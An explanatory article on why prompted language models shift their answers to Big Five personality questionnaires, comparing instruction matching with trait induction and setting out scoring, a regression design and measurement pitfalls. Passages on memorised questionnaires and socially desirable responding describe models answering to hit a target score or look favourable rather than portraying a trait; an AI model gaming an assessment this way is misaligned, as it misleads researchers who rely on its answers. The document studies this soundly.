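# Why prompted language models change their answers to personality questionnaires: restated wording or recognised trait

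## How an instruction changes a questionnaire score

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements about a person, and the respondent rates how well each one fits. Psychologists use these questionnaires to measure traits, which are fairly stable differences in how people think, feel and behave. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also given questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model rates each statement, and the researcher adds up the ratings to get a score. If the prompt first tells the model to be outgoing, its extraversion score usually rises.

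The change in score is easy to reproduce, but its cause is less clear. The model may raise its rating of a statement because the statement restates the instruction (instruction matching), or it may infer the trait behind the instruction and shift its answers to all items that measure that trait (construct-level induction).

### Items, traits and keys

Each statement in a questionnaire is called an item, and the attribute that a set of items is meant to measure is called a construct. A trait is one kind of construct. Most work on language models uses the Big Five traits: openness to experience (curious, imaginative), conscientiousness (organised, reliable), extraversion (outgoing, talkative), agreeableness (kind, forgiving) and neuroticism (anxious, tense). Gosling et al. (2003) describe these as broad factors at the top of a hierarchy. Each has two poles and summarises narrower facets. Extraversion,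 for example, has introversion as its opposite pole and includes sociability.

Psychologists developed and validated these questionnaires on people. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personality Without Persons?* that it remains unclear whether the questionnaires apply to language models. It is safest to read a model's trait score only as a summary of its answers.

The items quoted here come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection. Its 50-item Big Five questionnaire has ten items for each trait. Some are forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates more of the trait, such as "Start conversations" for extraversion. Others are reverse-keyed, so agreement indicates less of it, such as "Don't talk a lot". Mixing the two encourages respondents to attend to what each item says. It also means that a respondent who gives all ten extraversion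 items the highest rating gets a middling score, because five are keyed in each direction.

The names of two IPIP scales can mislead. The fourth scale measures emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, so "Worry about things" is reverse-keyed on that scale but forward-keyed when a study reports neuroticism instead. The fifth is called "Intellect/Imagination", and studies of language models commonly treat it as openness.

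The scoring rule is short. Under IPIP's instructions a forward-keyed item earns 1 point for "Very Inaccurate" and 5 for "Very Accurate", a reverse-keyed item earns the same points in the opposite order, and the scale score is the sum. A reverse-keyed item with rating *r* therefore earns 6 − *r* points. Researchers who test language models usually divide the sum by the number of items, as Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) do in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*:

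trait score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the points for the *n* items of the trait. The result lies between 1 and 5 however long the questionnaire is.

### One prompt, answered twice

A complete prompt consists of an instruction, an item and a set of answer options. In the example below, the instruction is the one Kao and Volkova gave to six models in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, a workshop paper from March 2026. The item is from IPIP.

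> You have High Extraversion.
>
> Statement: "Start conversations."
>
> How well does this statement describe you? Answer with one number: 1 (very inaccurate), 2 (moderately inaccurate), 3 (neither), 4 (moderately accurate) or 5 (very accurate).

The uninstructed version omits the first line. Suppose the model answers 3 without the instruction and 5 with it. The item is forward-keyed, so these answers earn 3 and 5 points. If the item were "Don't talk a lot", which is reverse-keyed, a model that became more extraverted would lower its rating, perhaps from 3 to 1, and its points would again rise from 3 to 5. The table shows the scoring for all ten extraversion items, using invented ratings.

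| Item | Key | Rating without instruction | Rating with instruction | Points without | Points with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | + | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Feel comfortable around people | + | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Start conversations | + | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | + | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Don't mind being the center of attention | + | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
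| Don't talk a lot | − | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Keep in the background | − | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Have little to say | − | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Don't like to draw attention to myself | − | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Am quiet around strangers | − | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Mean (trait score)** | | | | **3.0** | **4.6** |

Studies differ in how they obtain the rating. Jiang and colleagues had most of their models write out the chosen option. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave each as a continuation of the prompt. They also put each item in a separate prompt, so that no item could affect the answer to another.

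### What the instruction may contain

Researchers have written the first line of such a prompt in several ways, some of which use much more of the questionnaire's wording than others.

The simplest instruction only names a trait. Kao and Volkova used "You have High Extraversion" and equivalent prompts for the other traits. Jiang and colleagues tested, among other prompts, "You are a/an X person", with a trait word in place of X. None of the 50 IPIP items contains the name of its trait, so the instruction and the items share no distinctive words. They can still be close in meaning, since an explanation of extraversion would soon mention talking and being with other people.

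A list of adjectives is a more specific instruction. Serapio-García and colleagues started with pairs of opposites, such as "silent" and "talkative", that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had collected as markers of the Big Five. They expanded these to 104 adjectives. One of their extraversion prompts reads "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous." Qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" turn each list into a scale of nine levels. Other researchers have since adopted the method, for example in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025).

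Some of these adjectives overlap with the wording of the 50 IPIP items. "Relaxed" appears in "Am relaxed most of the time", "irritable" shares a stem with "Get irritated easily", and "talkative" is close to "Don't talk a lot", but "bold" has no counterpart among the extraversion items. Another reason to expect resemblance is that Serapio-García and colleagues matched their adjectives to the traits and facets of the IPIP-NEO, a 300-item questionnaire, and then measured the effect with the same questionnaire.

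A behavioural description specifies what the person does. Jiang and colleagues produced theirs with a method called Personality Prompting, or P². It replaces a trait name with descriptive keywords from psychological research, then has the model itself write several sentences about people who fit those keywords. These sentences become the instruction. Such descriptions can be very close in meaning to questionnaire items, because most items also describe behaviour. For example, "You speak first when you meet someone new" (an invented description) shares no words with the item "Start conversations" but means nearly the same thing. How close a P² instruction is to the items depends on what the model writes.

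Biographies usually share little wording with questionnaire items. Serapio-García and colleagues used 50 short self-descriptions from a dialogue dataset, with sentences such as "I like to remodel homes", to vary the prompts. To change a trait, they added adjectives after the biography. Some biographical details still hint at a trait. One of their sample biographies mentions a job in an animal shelter, and a reader might well expect that person to be sympathetic.

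A demographic label gives only a category such as age, sex or occupation, as in the invented example "You are a 70-year-old farmer". It contains almost no wording from the questionnaire items, so if the answers change, the model is probably drawing on what it has learned about such people, including stereotypes.

### Score changes as evidence of induction

The researchers who first combined instructions with questionnaires wanted to know whether they could give a model a chosen personality. They took a large change in the trait score as a sign that they had succeeded.

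Jiang and colleagues built the Machine Personality Inventory from items, most of them from IPIP, rewritten in the second person ("You love large parties"). Each item has five options, from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". On the 120-item version, GPT-3.5 scored 3.58 for agreeableness without an instruction and 5.00 with a P² instruction. The standard deviation across the agreeableness items was zero, so the model must have given the highest-scoring answer to every item, whether that was "Very Accurate" or "Very Inaccurate". Jiang and colleagues concluded that P² had induced a specific personality.

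Their other results are less consistent. The bare trait name raised extraversion as much as the P² description did, from 4.00 to 4.58. For neuroticism, the bare name lowered the score from 3.12 to 2.83 instead of raising it, while P² raised it to 3.75. The P² instruction for extraversion raised extraversion by 0.58 but lowered neuroticism by 1.54, so an instruction can evidently change a trait it doesn't mention more than the one it targets.

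In a larger study, Serapio-García and colleagues combined five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies into 2,250 prompts, and had each model answer all 300 IPIP-NEO items under every prompt. GPT-4o's median extraversion score was 1.02 at the lowest level and 4.90 at the highest, almost the whole range of the scale. These figures compare two opposite instructions, so they do not show how far either one moved the model from its uninstructed answers. Traits that the instructions did not target stayed steadier than in the GPT-3.5 results. In one 62-billion-parameter model, for instance, median openness remained near 3 while the instructions targeted other traits, although conscientiousness and neuroticism fluctuated more. Both groups later tested the models' free writing, but the questionnaire scores were their first evidence that the instructions had worked.

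Prompting still changes scores. Kao and Volkova ran their one-line instruction 100 times for each model, trait and level, and GPT-4o Mini averaged 1.15 when instructed to show low extraversion and 4.93 when instructed to show high extraversion. Their six models were no longer new when the paper appeared, but Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (*Psychological Steering in LLMs*, 2025) also found prompting consistently effective with models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families.

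Kao and Volkova also looked at single items, and found some whose scores hardly changed. They counted an answer as a failure under a low-trait instruction if the item still scored 3 or more. Claude 3 Haiku failed on "Feel comfortable around people" in every low-extraversion run, although its average score for the trait was only 2.19. GPT-4o Mini failed on "Am quick to understand things" in 98 of 100 low-openness runs. This second case may not be a failure. The item belongs to the Intellect/Imagination scale, and a person can dislike novelty without being slow, so a model might portray low openness accurately without changing its rating on this item.

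A trait score averages over such differences. Five of the ten extraversion items in the table are about talking or keeping quiet. If a researcher tells a model it is talkative, its extraversion score might rise from 3.0 to 4.0. A two-point gain on each of those five items, with no change on the rest, would suggest that the model had followed the wording, while a one-point gain on all ten would suggest that it had recognised the trait. Both patterns give a score of 4.0, so the researcher cannot tell from the score alone which occurred.

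## The competing explanations and what each predicts

Instruction matching and construct-level induction make different predictions about which questionnaire items an instruction will affect. Both names are descriptive rather than established terms. Each explanation has several versions, and evidence against a crude version may not rule out a subtler one.

### Instruction matching: words, meaning, implication

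If a model matches items to its instructions, its answer to an item changes because of the item's content, whichever trait the item measures. In the simplest version of this explanation, only shared words matter. The instruction "You are talkative" should then change the answer to "Is talkative", an item in the Big Five Inventory (BFI), another common questionnaire, because the item repeats the instruction's one distinctive word. It should not change the answer to "Has a lot to say", one of several rewordings of that item in *The Unsampled Truth* (2026). Word overlap also ignores negation. The instruction "You talk a lot" shares three words with the item "Don't talk a lot", so a model that responded only to overlap would agree with the item more, although a talkative person should agree with it less.

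A model that responds to similar meaning would also change its answer to "Has a lot to say". Researchers usually estimate similarity of meaning with a sentence encoder, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Encoders capture an item's topic better than its direction, meaning whether agreeing with it indicates more or less of the trait. *semanticfa* (2026), which describes software for analysing questionnaires from their wording alone, reports similarities for all 1,225 pairs of items in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. Items that measure the same trait in opposite directions had a mean similarity of .58, about the same as items from different traits (.57). But in the ratings of the 874,434 people who had answered the questionnaire, the opposite-keyed pairs correlated at −.34 on average and the pairs from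 different traits at .02. A researcher testing for matching by meaning therefore has to judge separately whether each item agrees with the instruction or contradicts it.

The most demanding version of the restated-wording explanation is that the model matches instructions to items by logical implication. An instruction implies an item if anyone who fits the instruction must also fit the item. For example, "You chat with everyone you meet" implies that "Am quiet around strangers" is false, although the sentences share no distinctive word and neither paraphrases the other. A model that matches this way has to reason, but it doesn't need a concept of extraversion.

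This definition has to stay strict. People who chat with everyone are probably also happy to be the centre of attention, but the instruction doesn't guarantee it. If "implies" included "makes likely", instruction matching would cover any inference the model could draw, and no result could count against it.

### Construct-level induction, weak and strong

In the weak form of construct-level induction, the model works out which trait lies behind the instruction and answers as a person who scores high on that trait would, even on items that don't resemble the instruction. A model told "You talk a lot" should agree more with "Don't mind being the center of attention" and less with "Keep in the background", because an extravert would. The weak form covers only questionnaire answers, so it fits both a model that portrays an extraverted person and one that identifies the scale and picks whatever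 earns a high score, as a job applicant might on a personality test.

The strong form adds that the instruction puts the model into a state, meaning an internal condition that persists through the prompt and governs its behaviour across different tasks. This use of "state" implies nothing about feelings. A model in such a state might choose a crowded party over a quiet dinner when planning an evening, even though nobody has mentioned parties.

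Changed behaviour is weaker evidence for the strong form than it may seem. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* cites earlier findings that personality prompts affect cooperation and deception. But if a prompt contains the word "cooperative", a model that cooperates is only following the instruction. Behaviour supports the strong form only if it belongs to the trait and the prompt doesn't mention it.

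Both forms also depend on how broad a construct the model infers. A model might take "You talk a lot" as a sign of sociability, which is only one facet of extraversion, rather than of the whole trait. It would then change its answers to the items about talking and company but not to those about attention. That would be induction of a narrower construct, but on a single extraversion scale it would look much like matching by meaning.

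### Rival explanations

An instruction could also change how the model answers questionnaires in general. It might make the model agree more with everything (acquiescence) or describe itself more favourably (social desirability). Either change can raise an extraversion score without any response to extraversion itself. Social desirability is the more serious rival explanation, since most people would consider it flattering to be sociable, reliable, kind and calm. Zierahn and colleagues compared models rather than instructions, and found that four of the Big Five collapsed into a single factor, as one would expect if the models differed mainly in how favourably they answered. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes a trade-off between removing this tendency and keeping the persona, which varies across models.

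Another possibility is that the model follows associations that spread beyond the trait. Text by and about people links many characteristics, so a model told that someone is talkative may also adjust its answers about worry, loneliness or life satisfaction. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, show how readily models do this. They had 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, mood and loneliness. They gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and had it predict the student's answers to the other six, then compared the correlations between subscales in the model's answers with those in the students' own. A slope of 1 would mean equally strong correlations. Among the instruction-tuned models (those with further training to follow requests), the larger ones exaggerated the human pattern,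 with the slope rising from 0.52 for the smallest model (half a billion parameters) to 1.53 for the largest (14 billion).

These prompts contained a whole set of answers rather than a trait instruction, so they don't show what "You are talkative" would do. They do show that a model can carry information about a person from one construct to another. For remote items of the target trait, the association explanation predicts nearly the same thing as induction, because the items of a trait correlate in people. But pure construct-level induction predicts changes only within the target trait, while association also predicts changes in any trait the model has learned to connect with it.

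### A regression with one coefficient for each explanation

A single equation can hold most of these explanations. For each item *i*,

raw shift of item *i* = α + β·sᵢ + γ·tᵢ + δ·vᵢ + errorᵢ

The raw shift is the rating with the instruction minus the rating without it, before any reverse scoring. For an instruction meant to raise a trait, the other quantities are as follows.

- sᵢ is the item's similarity to the instruction, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a restatement. To test matching by meaning or implication, the researcher gives it a minus sign if the item contradicts the instruction. To test matching by shared words, it stays positive, since overlap has no direction.
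- tᵢ is +1 for a forward-keyed item of the target trait, −1 for a reverse-keyed one and 0 for an item of any other trait.
- vᵢ is the item's desirability: positive if agreement makes the respondent look good, negative if it makes the respondent look bad, and 0 if it does neither.

The coefficients are in rating points. If γ is 1 and the other coefficients are 0, every forward-keyed item of the trait rises by one point and every reverse-keyed item falls by one, whatever its wording. Instruction matching makes β large. Both forms of construct-level induction make γ large, so γ can't be used to distinguish the weak form from the strong one. A general rise in agreement appears in α, which is the shift shared by all items. A general move towards flattering answers appears in δ.

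The raw shift is the right outcome to measure here because reverse scoring would hide the rise in agreement. If a model rates every item one point higher, its keyed shift is +1 on forward-keyed items and −1 on reverse-keyed ones, and these cancel in a balanced scale.

The zero point of s also needs care, because embeddings seldom give unrelated texts a similarity of zero. In *semanticfa*, for example, items of different traits have a similarity of .57. Unless the researcher subtracts such a baseline, α will include part of the effect of similarity.

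Associations beyond the trait fall into the error term unless the researcher adds a variable for each other trait, coded in the same way as t. An extraversion instruction that lowers neuroticism, as one did in GPT-3.5, would give the neuroticism variable a negative coefficient. Desirability could also produce that result, since appearing calm is flattering, but it would have to raise agreeableness and conscientiousness at the same time.

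The table gives the predictions for a narrow instruction such as "You talk a lot". Near items are close to the instruction in wording or meaning, and remote items belong to the same trait but concern something else.

| Explanation | Large coefficient | Near items | Remote items of the same trait | Reverse-keyed items | Other traits | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by shared words | β, s without sign | Rise with the overlap | No change | Rise if they share words, which is the wrong direction | Change only where words recur | No prediction |
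| Matching by meaning or implication | β, s with sign | Large shift | Little or none | Fall if they contradict the instruction | Little or none | Changes only as the instruction says |
| Weak induction | γ | Shift | Shift | Fall, including remote ones | Little or none | No change needed |
| Strong induction | γ | Shift | Shift | Fall, including remote ones | Little or none | Changes across the trait, beyond what the instruction says |
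| General agreement | α | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise | No prediction |
| General desirability | δ | Rise if flattering | Rise if flattering | Fall if unflattering | Follow the same rule | No prediction |
| Associations beyond the trait | Added variables for other traits | Shift | Shift | Fall | Shift in line with learned associations | May change in associated traits too |

The explanations don't exclude one another, and a positive β is only weak evidence against construct-level induction. The prompt "You talk a lot" makes it certain that the person talks a lot but only probable that the person enjoys attention. A model that infers extraversion correctly should therefore change its answers more on items close to the prompt, and the regression would give both a positive β and a positive γ. A γ close to zero would count against construct-level induction.

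A positive γ can also mislead if s measures similarity poorly. When an encoder fails to detect that an instruction implies an item, the fitted equation will probably attribute the item's shift to t, which inflates γ.

### Why the instruction has to be narrow

"You are extraverted" looks like the natural way to test whether a model understands extraversion, but it can't separate the two explanations. The word is a summary of what the items describe. Anyone who knows its meaning can derive an answer to each extraversion item directly, so the instruction in effect implies all of them, with a plus sign for the forward-keyed items and a minus sign for the reverse-keyed ones. In the regression, s then equals some constant *c* times t for every item, and

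β·sᵢ + γ·tᵢ = (β·c + γ)·tᵢ

The data determine only the sum β·c + γ. Any values of β and γ that give the same sum fit equally well, and adding more items or models wouldn't separate them.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) report results in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* that suggest this overlap exists in practice. They used a sentence encoder to compare each item of the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) with short definitions of the five traits. For 77 per cent of the items, the closest definition was that of the trait the item measures. An instruction that names or defines a trait will therefore tend to be most similar to that trait's items.

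A narrow behavioural instruction is more similar to some of a trait's items than to others. For example, "You talk a lot" is close in meaning to the five IPIP extraversion items about talking or keeping quiet, but not to the other five. The next table expresses the two routes to a one-point gain, described earlier, in terms of the regression. For simplicity, it treats similarity as all or nothing and compares pure matching by meaning (β = 2) with pure induction (γ = 1).

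| Items | Number | s | t | Raw shift under matching | Raw shift under induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, forward-keyed ("Start conversations") | 2 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Talking, reverse-keyed ("Have little to say") | 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Other, forward-keyed ("Don't mind being the center of attention") | 3 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Other, reverse-keyed ("Keep in the background") | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
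| **Change in trait score** | | | | **+1.0** | **+1.0** |

The answers to the five remote items change only under induction. If the prompt were "You are extraverted", all ten items would have s = ±1, so β = 1 and γ = 1 would give the same predictions.

If the remote items move, and no general change in agreement or desirability accounts for it, that is strong evidence against matching. If they don't move, the result is less clear. The model may be matching, or it may have inferred the trait without applying it to those items, since many talkative people dislike being stared at. A researcher can reduce the doubt by running several narrow instructions for the same trait, such as one about talking, one about attention and one about parties, and checking whether each leaves the remaining items unchanged.

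### Can models tell what an item measures?

Construct-level induction requires that the model can connect an item with its trait. Song and colleagues tested this with no persona or trait instruction in the prompt. They showed a model one item with the name and definition of one construct and asked whether the item measured that construct, "yes" or "no". They repeated this for every item-construct pair. For the Big Five items, they told the model to include reverse-scored items.

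The items came from longer and shorter versions of the Big Five Inventory and the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which measures ten values such as security, achievement and benevolence. For comparison, Song and colleagues used 520 realistic items, each pairing a real query with a possible response. The queries included requests to chatbots and letters to advice columns. Earlier researchers had linked these responses to traits and values by having 681 people rate how similar each response was to their own thinking. If people high in agreeableness tended to identify with a response, the researchers tagged it with agreeableness.

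The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of the construct's items to which it answers "yes"):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. The chance score depends on how many items each construct has, so the last column gives the approximate score of a respondent who always answers "yes", calculated from the item counts.

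| Items | Mean F1, seven models | Lowest and highest model | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | .83 | .67 to .98 | .33 |
| BFI-10 | .80 | .58 to 1.00 | .33 |
| PVQ-40 | .69 | .49 to .79 | .18 |
| PVQ-21 | .72 | .49 to .87 | .18 |
| Realistic scenarios | .09 | .05 to .11 | .12 |

All seven models recognised questionnaire items far better than they would have by always answering "yes". On the realistic scenarios they did no better than that, and the larger models had no advantage. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to the wording. The item about having "a forgiving nature" more or less describes agreeableness, while one of the agreeableness scenarios is about a disagreement over whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing.

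The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. For the scenarios, the question was whether the item "primarily" measured the construct. A scenario could have several tags, so a model that applied "primarily" strictly would reject some correct pairings. The tags also came from correlations in people's ratings, and the text may not show the reason for them. Even so, the high scores were for items that make their trait obvious. A model might change its answers to all ten extraversion items on a questionnaire and still fail to recognise that a situation calls for an extraverted response.

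High recognition scores are also weaker evidence of induction because the model was given the definition. It may have recognised some items by matching their meaning to that definition, as it could with an instruction. A sentence encoder could match most items to the right definition without any instruction.

### Memorised questionnaires

Models may also know these questionnaires from their training data, since the items and scoring rules appear in papers and on websites. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked for such knowledge in 21 models, using BFI-44, PVQ-40 and questionnaires on moral foundations and on "dark" traits such as narcissism.

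Han and colleagues first tested whether models could recall the items. Models rarely reproduced an item word for word when given the questionnaire's name and the item's number, partly because some refused. When the researchers masked the key word of a BFI-44 item, the models supplied it 36 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 82 per cent of the time. Some of these words would be hard to guess from the rest of the item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved".

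Given an item, the questionnaire's name and its list of constructs, the models almost always identified the construct the item measures, with a mean F1 of .98 on BFI-44 and about .95 over all four questionnaires. Most also correctly gave the number of points each answer option earns, including for reverse-keyed items. On BFI-44, eleven of the 21 models made no scoring errors. The two Llama 3.1 models were wrong by more than a point per option on average.

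In the last task, Han and colleagues gave the model an item, its construct and a target score (the lowest, middle or highest possible), and asked for the answer that would earn that score. All three GPT-5 models hit every target on BFI-44. The average error over all 21 models was 0.35 points, and Llama 3.1 70B missed by 0.85.

Han and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of contamination, but they tested only published questionnaires. Someone who had never seen the BFI could assign "Is talkative" to extraversion and work out that a talkative person should agree with it. Without newly written items for comparison, the construct and scoring tasks can't show whether a model remembers the items or understands them. The missing-word task is better evidence of memory.

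A model that knows the construct and the scoring direction of every item, however it learned them, can produce the full pattern of weak induction, including on remote and reverse-keyed items, without portraying anyone. It only has to treat "You have High Extraversion" as a request for a high score. A large γ on a well-known questionnaire could therefore reflect simple test-taking, and researchers who want to rule that out need items the model can't have seen.

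### Recognising a trait and using it

In both studies the researchers explicitly asked the model to recognise the trait. Song and colleagues supplied the definition and asked the question. In the target-score task, Han and colleagues supplied the construct, the target and a reminder to reverse the scoring where needed. An ordinary questionnaire prompt contains none of this, so a model may be able to classify "Keep in the background" when asked but rate it without reference to extraversion.

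Song and colleagues' own figures show that a model can recognise traits well without answering consistently. Besides testing recognition, they had the same models answer BFI-44 without an instruction and calculated how much of the variation in item scores depended on which trait an item measured. This share, η² (eta squared), would be about .09 if the traits made no difference. GPT-OSS-120B recognised constructs almost perfectly (F1 = .98), but its η² was only .15, which is not reliably above chance. Gemma3-4B was the worst at recognition (F1 = .67) and had the highest η², .79. Across the seven models, the correlation between F1 and η² is about −.7. Seven models are too few to establish that better recognition goes with less consistent answers, but the figures do not support the idea that a model which recognises a trait will answer accordingly.

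This comparison is limited because a model without an instruction has no particular reason to answer a trait's items consistently, so GPT-OSS-120B might well draw on its knowledge once a prompt tells it to be extraverted. A high η² can also come from desirability, if a model gives flattering answers throughout and the traits differ in how flattering they are. Song and colleagues found better evidence that recognition plays some part in the answers. When they reworded the BFI-44 items to make the traits less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent within traits.

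The same distinction between having information and using it applies inside the model. Hsu and colleagues examined activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt, and used them to derive a direction for each of 16 psychological subscales. In the larger instruction-tuned models, subscales that correlate in people tended to have similar directions. The wording of the items explained almost none of this. Across all 14 models, the average correlation with the human pattern was .115 before controlling for the similarity of the item texts and .113 afterwards. So the directions are organised partly by construct, not only by vocabulary. But Hsu and colleagues say they have not shown that the models' answers depend on these directions.

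## Measuring the shift of each item

The regression needs a raw shift for every item, but the two ratings used to calculate each shift depend on the rest of the prompt, how the researcher lists the answer options and chance, as well as on the instruction. If these other factors affect some items more than others, the shifts can look like instruction matching or construct-level induction when neither has occurred.

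### Two baselines

The usual baseline is the same prompt without the instruction. For example, *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* first gave each model BFI-44 with no personality instruction and repeated the measurement 20 times.

A weakness of this baseline is that it compares a prompt that describes a person with one that describes nobody. Without a description, a chatbot may answer as a computer program that doesn't go to parties, so any description of a human could change its answer to "Talk to a lot of different people at parties". A second baseline addresses this by replacing the instruction with an irrelevant one of the same length and form, such as "You own a bicycle" in place of "You talk a lot".

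Suppose the party item averages 2.6 with no instruction, 3.1 with the bicycle instruction and 4.3 with the talkative instruction. The raw shift is 1.7, but 0.5 of it comes from describing a person at all, which leaves 1.2 for talkativeness. No description is completely neutral (a cyclist might seem healthy or outdoorsy), so averaging over several irrelevant instructions is better than relying on one.

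### One item per conversation

A researcher can put the whole questionnaire in one prompt, ask the items in turn within one conversation, or start a new conversation for each item. *QSTN* (2025), which describes software for giving questionnaires to models, calls these battery, sequential and single-item presentation. A battery needs only one call to the model, but *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that the model may give less attention to each item.

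A more serious problem for comparing the two explanations is that earlier answers may influence later ones. A model that has just given "Start conversations" a 5 may rate "Don't mind being the center of attention" highly because a high rating is consistent with that answer. The remote item's rating would then shift even if the instruction alone had no effect on it, which would look like induction. Only presenting each item on its own rules this out.

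Earlier items affect later answers in some models. *CAPE* (2025) reports that trait profiles from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable when the items were reordered, but those from Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when all the items for a trait were grouped together.

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a larger scale. The study, PERSIST, used BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad (SD3), a 27-item questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers gave 23 open models the items one at a time, kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation, and repeated this in 250 random orders. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero, so differences between runs came from the order. The standard deviation of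 an item's rating across orders was smaller in larger models, but remained above 0.3 points even in models with more than 400 billion parameters.

If two independent runs each have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. A shift of 0.4 on one item could therefore come from reordering alone.

Tosato and colleagues also wrote 100 paraphrases of each item. In the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, ratings varied about as much with paraphrased items as with reordering alone. In the four larger models, ratings varied significantly more with paraphrased items. These results describe the spread of the ratings, so they don't show that paraphrasing consistently raises or lowers scores.

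Keeping the conversation history made the smaller models much less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. Presenting items one at a time may therefore give noisier ratings from a large model. It is still the right choice here, because some of the extra consistency may come from the model matching its earlier answers.

### Samples or probabilities

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one approach is to ask repeatedly and average the answers. If a model answers 4 in 70 per cent of runs and 5 in the rest, its true mean is 4.3, and the average of 20 runs has a standard error of about 0.10. The shift between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.14, which would fall to about 0.06 with 100 runs per average.

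The alternative is to read the probability the model assigns to each option and calculate the mean directly:

expected rating = (1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅) / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅)

If the model gives "3" a probability of .05, "4" .65 and "5" .20, with the remaining .10 on words that aren't options, the expected rating is 3.75 / 0.90 = 4.17. This method takes one call instead of repeated runs, but it requires access to the probabilities, which some hosted models don't provide. The first word of the output may also be a poor indicator of the final answer. As *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out, a model may begin with "My answer is" before it gives a rating. Supplying those opening words and reading the probabilities after them can reduce the problem.

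Neither method helps if the model is almost certain of its answer. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tested a model with four billion parameters on pairs of two-option questions. Kang counted a pair as saturated if one answer had a probability above .99 at more than half of the points measured. Of the 18 pairs, 17 were saturated, and a survey-respondent persona left seven of eight saturated. Spot checks with sampled answers agreed with the probabilities, so asking more often would only have produced the same answers. Five options may allow more spread than two, but checking for saturation takes little effort, and a researcher should do it before interpreting small shifts.

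### Both option orders

Models can also favour an option for its label or its place in the list. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale changed the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The base model had only about 3.5 billion parameters. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), however, found that reversing the direction of the numbers on rating scales generally made no significant difference, although multiple-choice questions showed order effects in every model tested.

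A model's preference for an option probably isn't constant, so subtracting one rating from the other may not cancel it. A model with no instruction has less information to guide its answer and may rely more on the format. *GYROval* (2026) describes the bias as specific to each model and reports that telling a model about the randomised options doesn't remove it. It concludes that changing the order is the only workable remedy for hosted models that return only text.

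Song and colleagues ran their questionnaire prompts with the options listed from high to low and from low to high. A researcher measuring shifts can do the same, convert both sets of answers to the original scale and average them. This removes a preference for the first or last option, but not a tendency to agree with the statement itself, which requires a separate test.

### Floors and ceilings

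An item that averages 4.6 without an instruction can rise by only 0.4, while one that averages 3.0 can rise by 2.0. Equal effects can therefore look unequal. To see by how much, rescale a rating *r* to a position *p* between 0 and 1 and take its log-odds:

p = (r − 1) / 4

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rating of 3.0 has log-odds of 0, and a rating of 4.6 has log-odds of 2.20. The table shows how three forward-keyed items shift if an instruction for the high pole adds 1.5 to each item's log-odds and an instruction for the low pole subtracts 1.5.

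| Baseline | With high-pole instruction | Shift | With low-pole instruction | Shift | High minus low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 4.90 | +0.30 | 3.67 | −0.93 | 1.23 |
| 3.0 | 4.27 | +1.27 | 1.73 | −1.27 | 2.54 |
| 2.0 | 3.40 | +1.40 | 1.28 | −0.72 | 2.12 |

Under the high-pole instruction, the item at 3.0 appears to move four times as far as the item at 4.6. If only the first item resembled the instruction, a researcher would mistake this difference for strong evidence of matching, even though the instruction had the same effect on both items. Reverse-keyed items have the same problem at the other end of the scale, because a high-pole instruction pushes them down towards 1.

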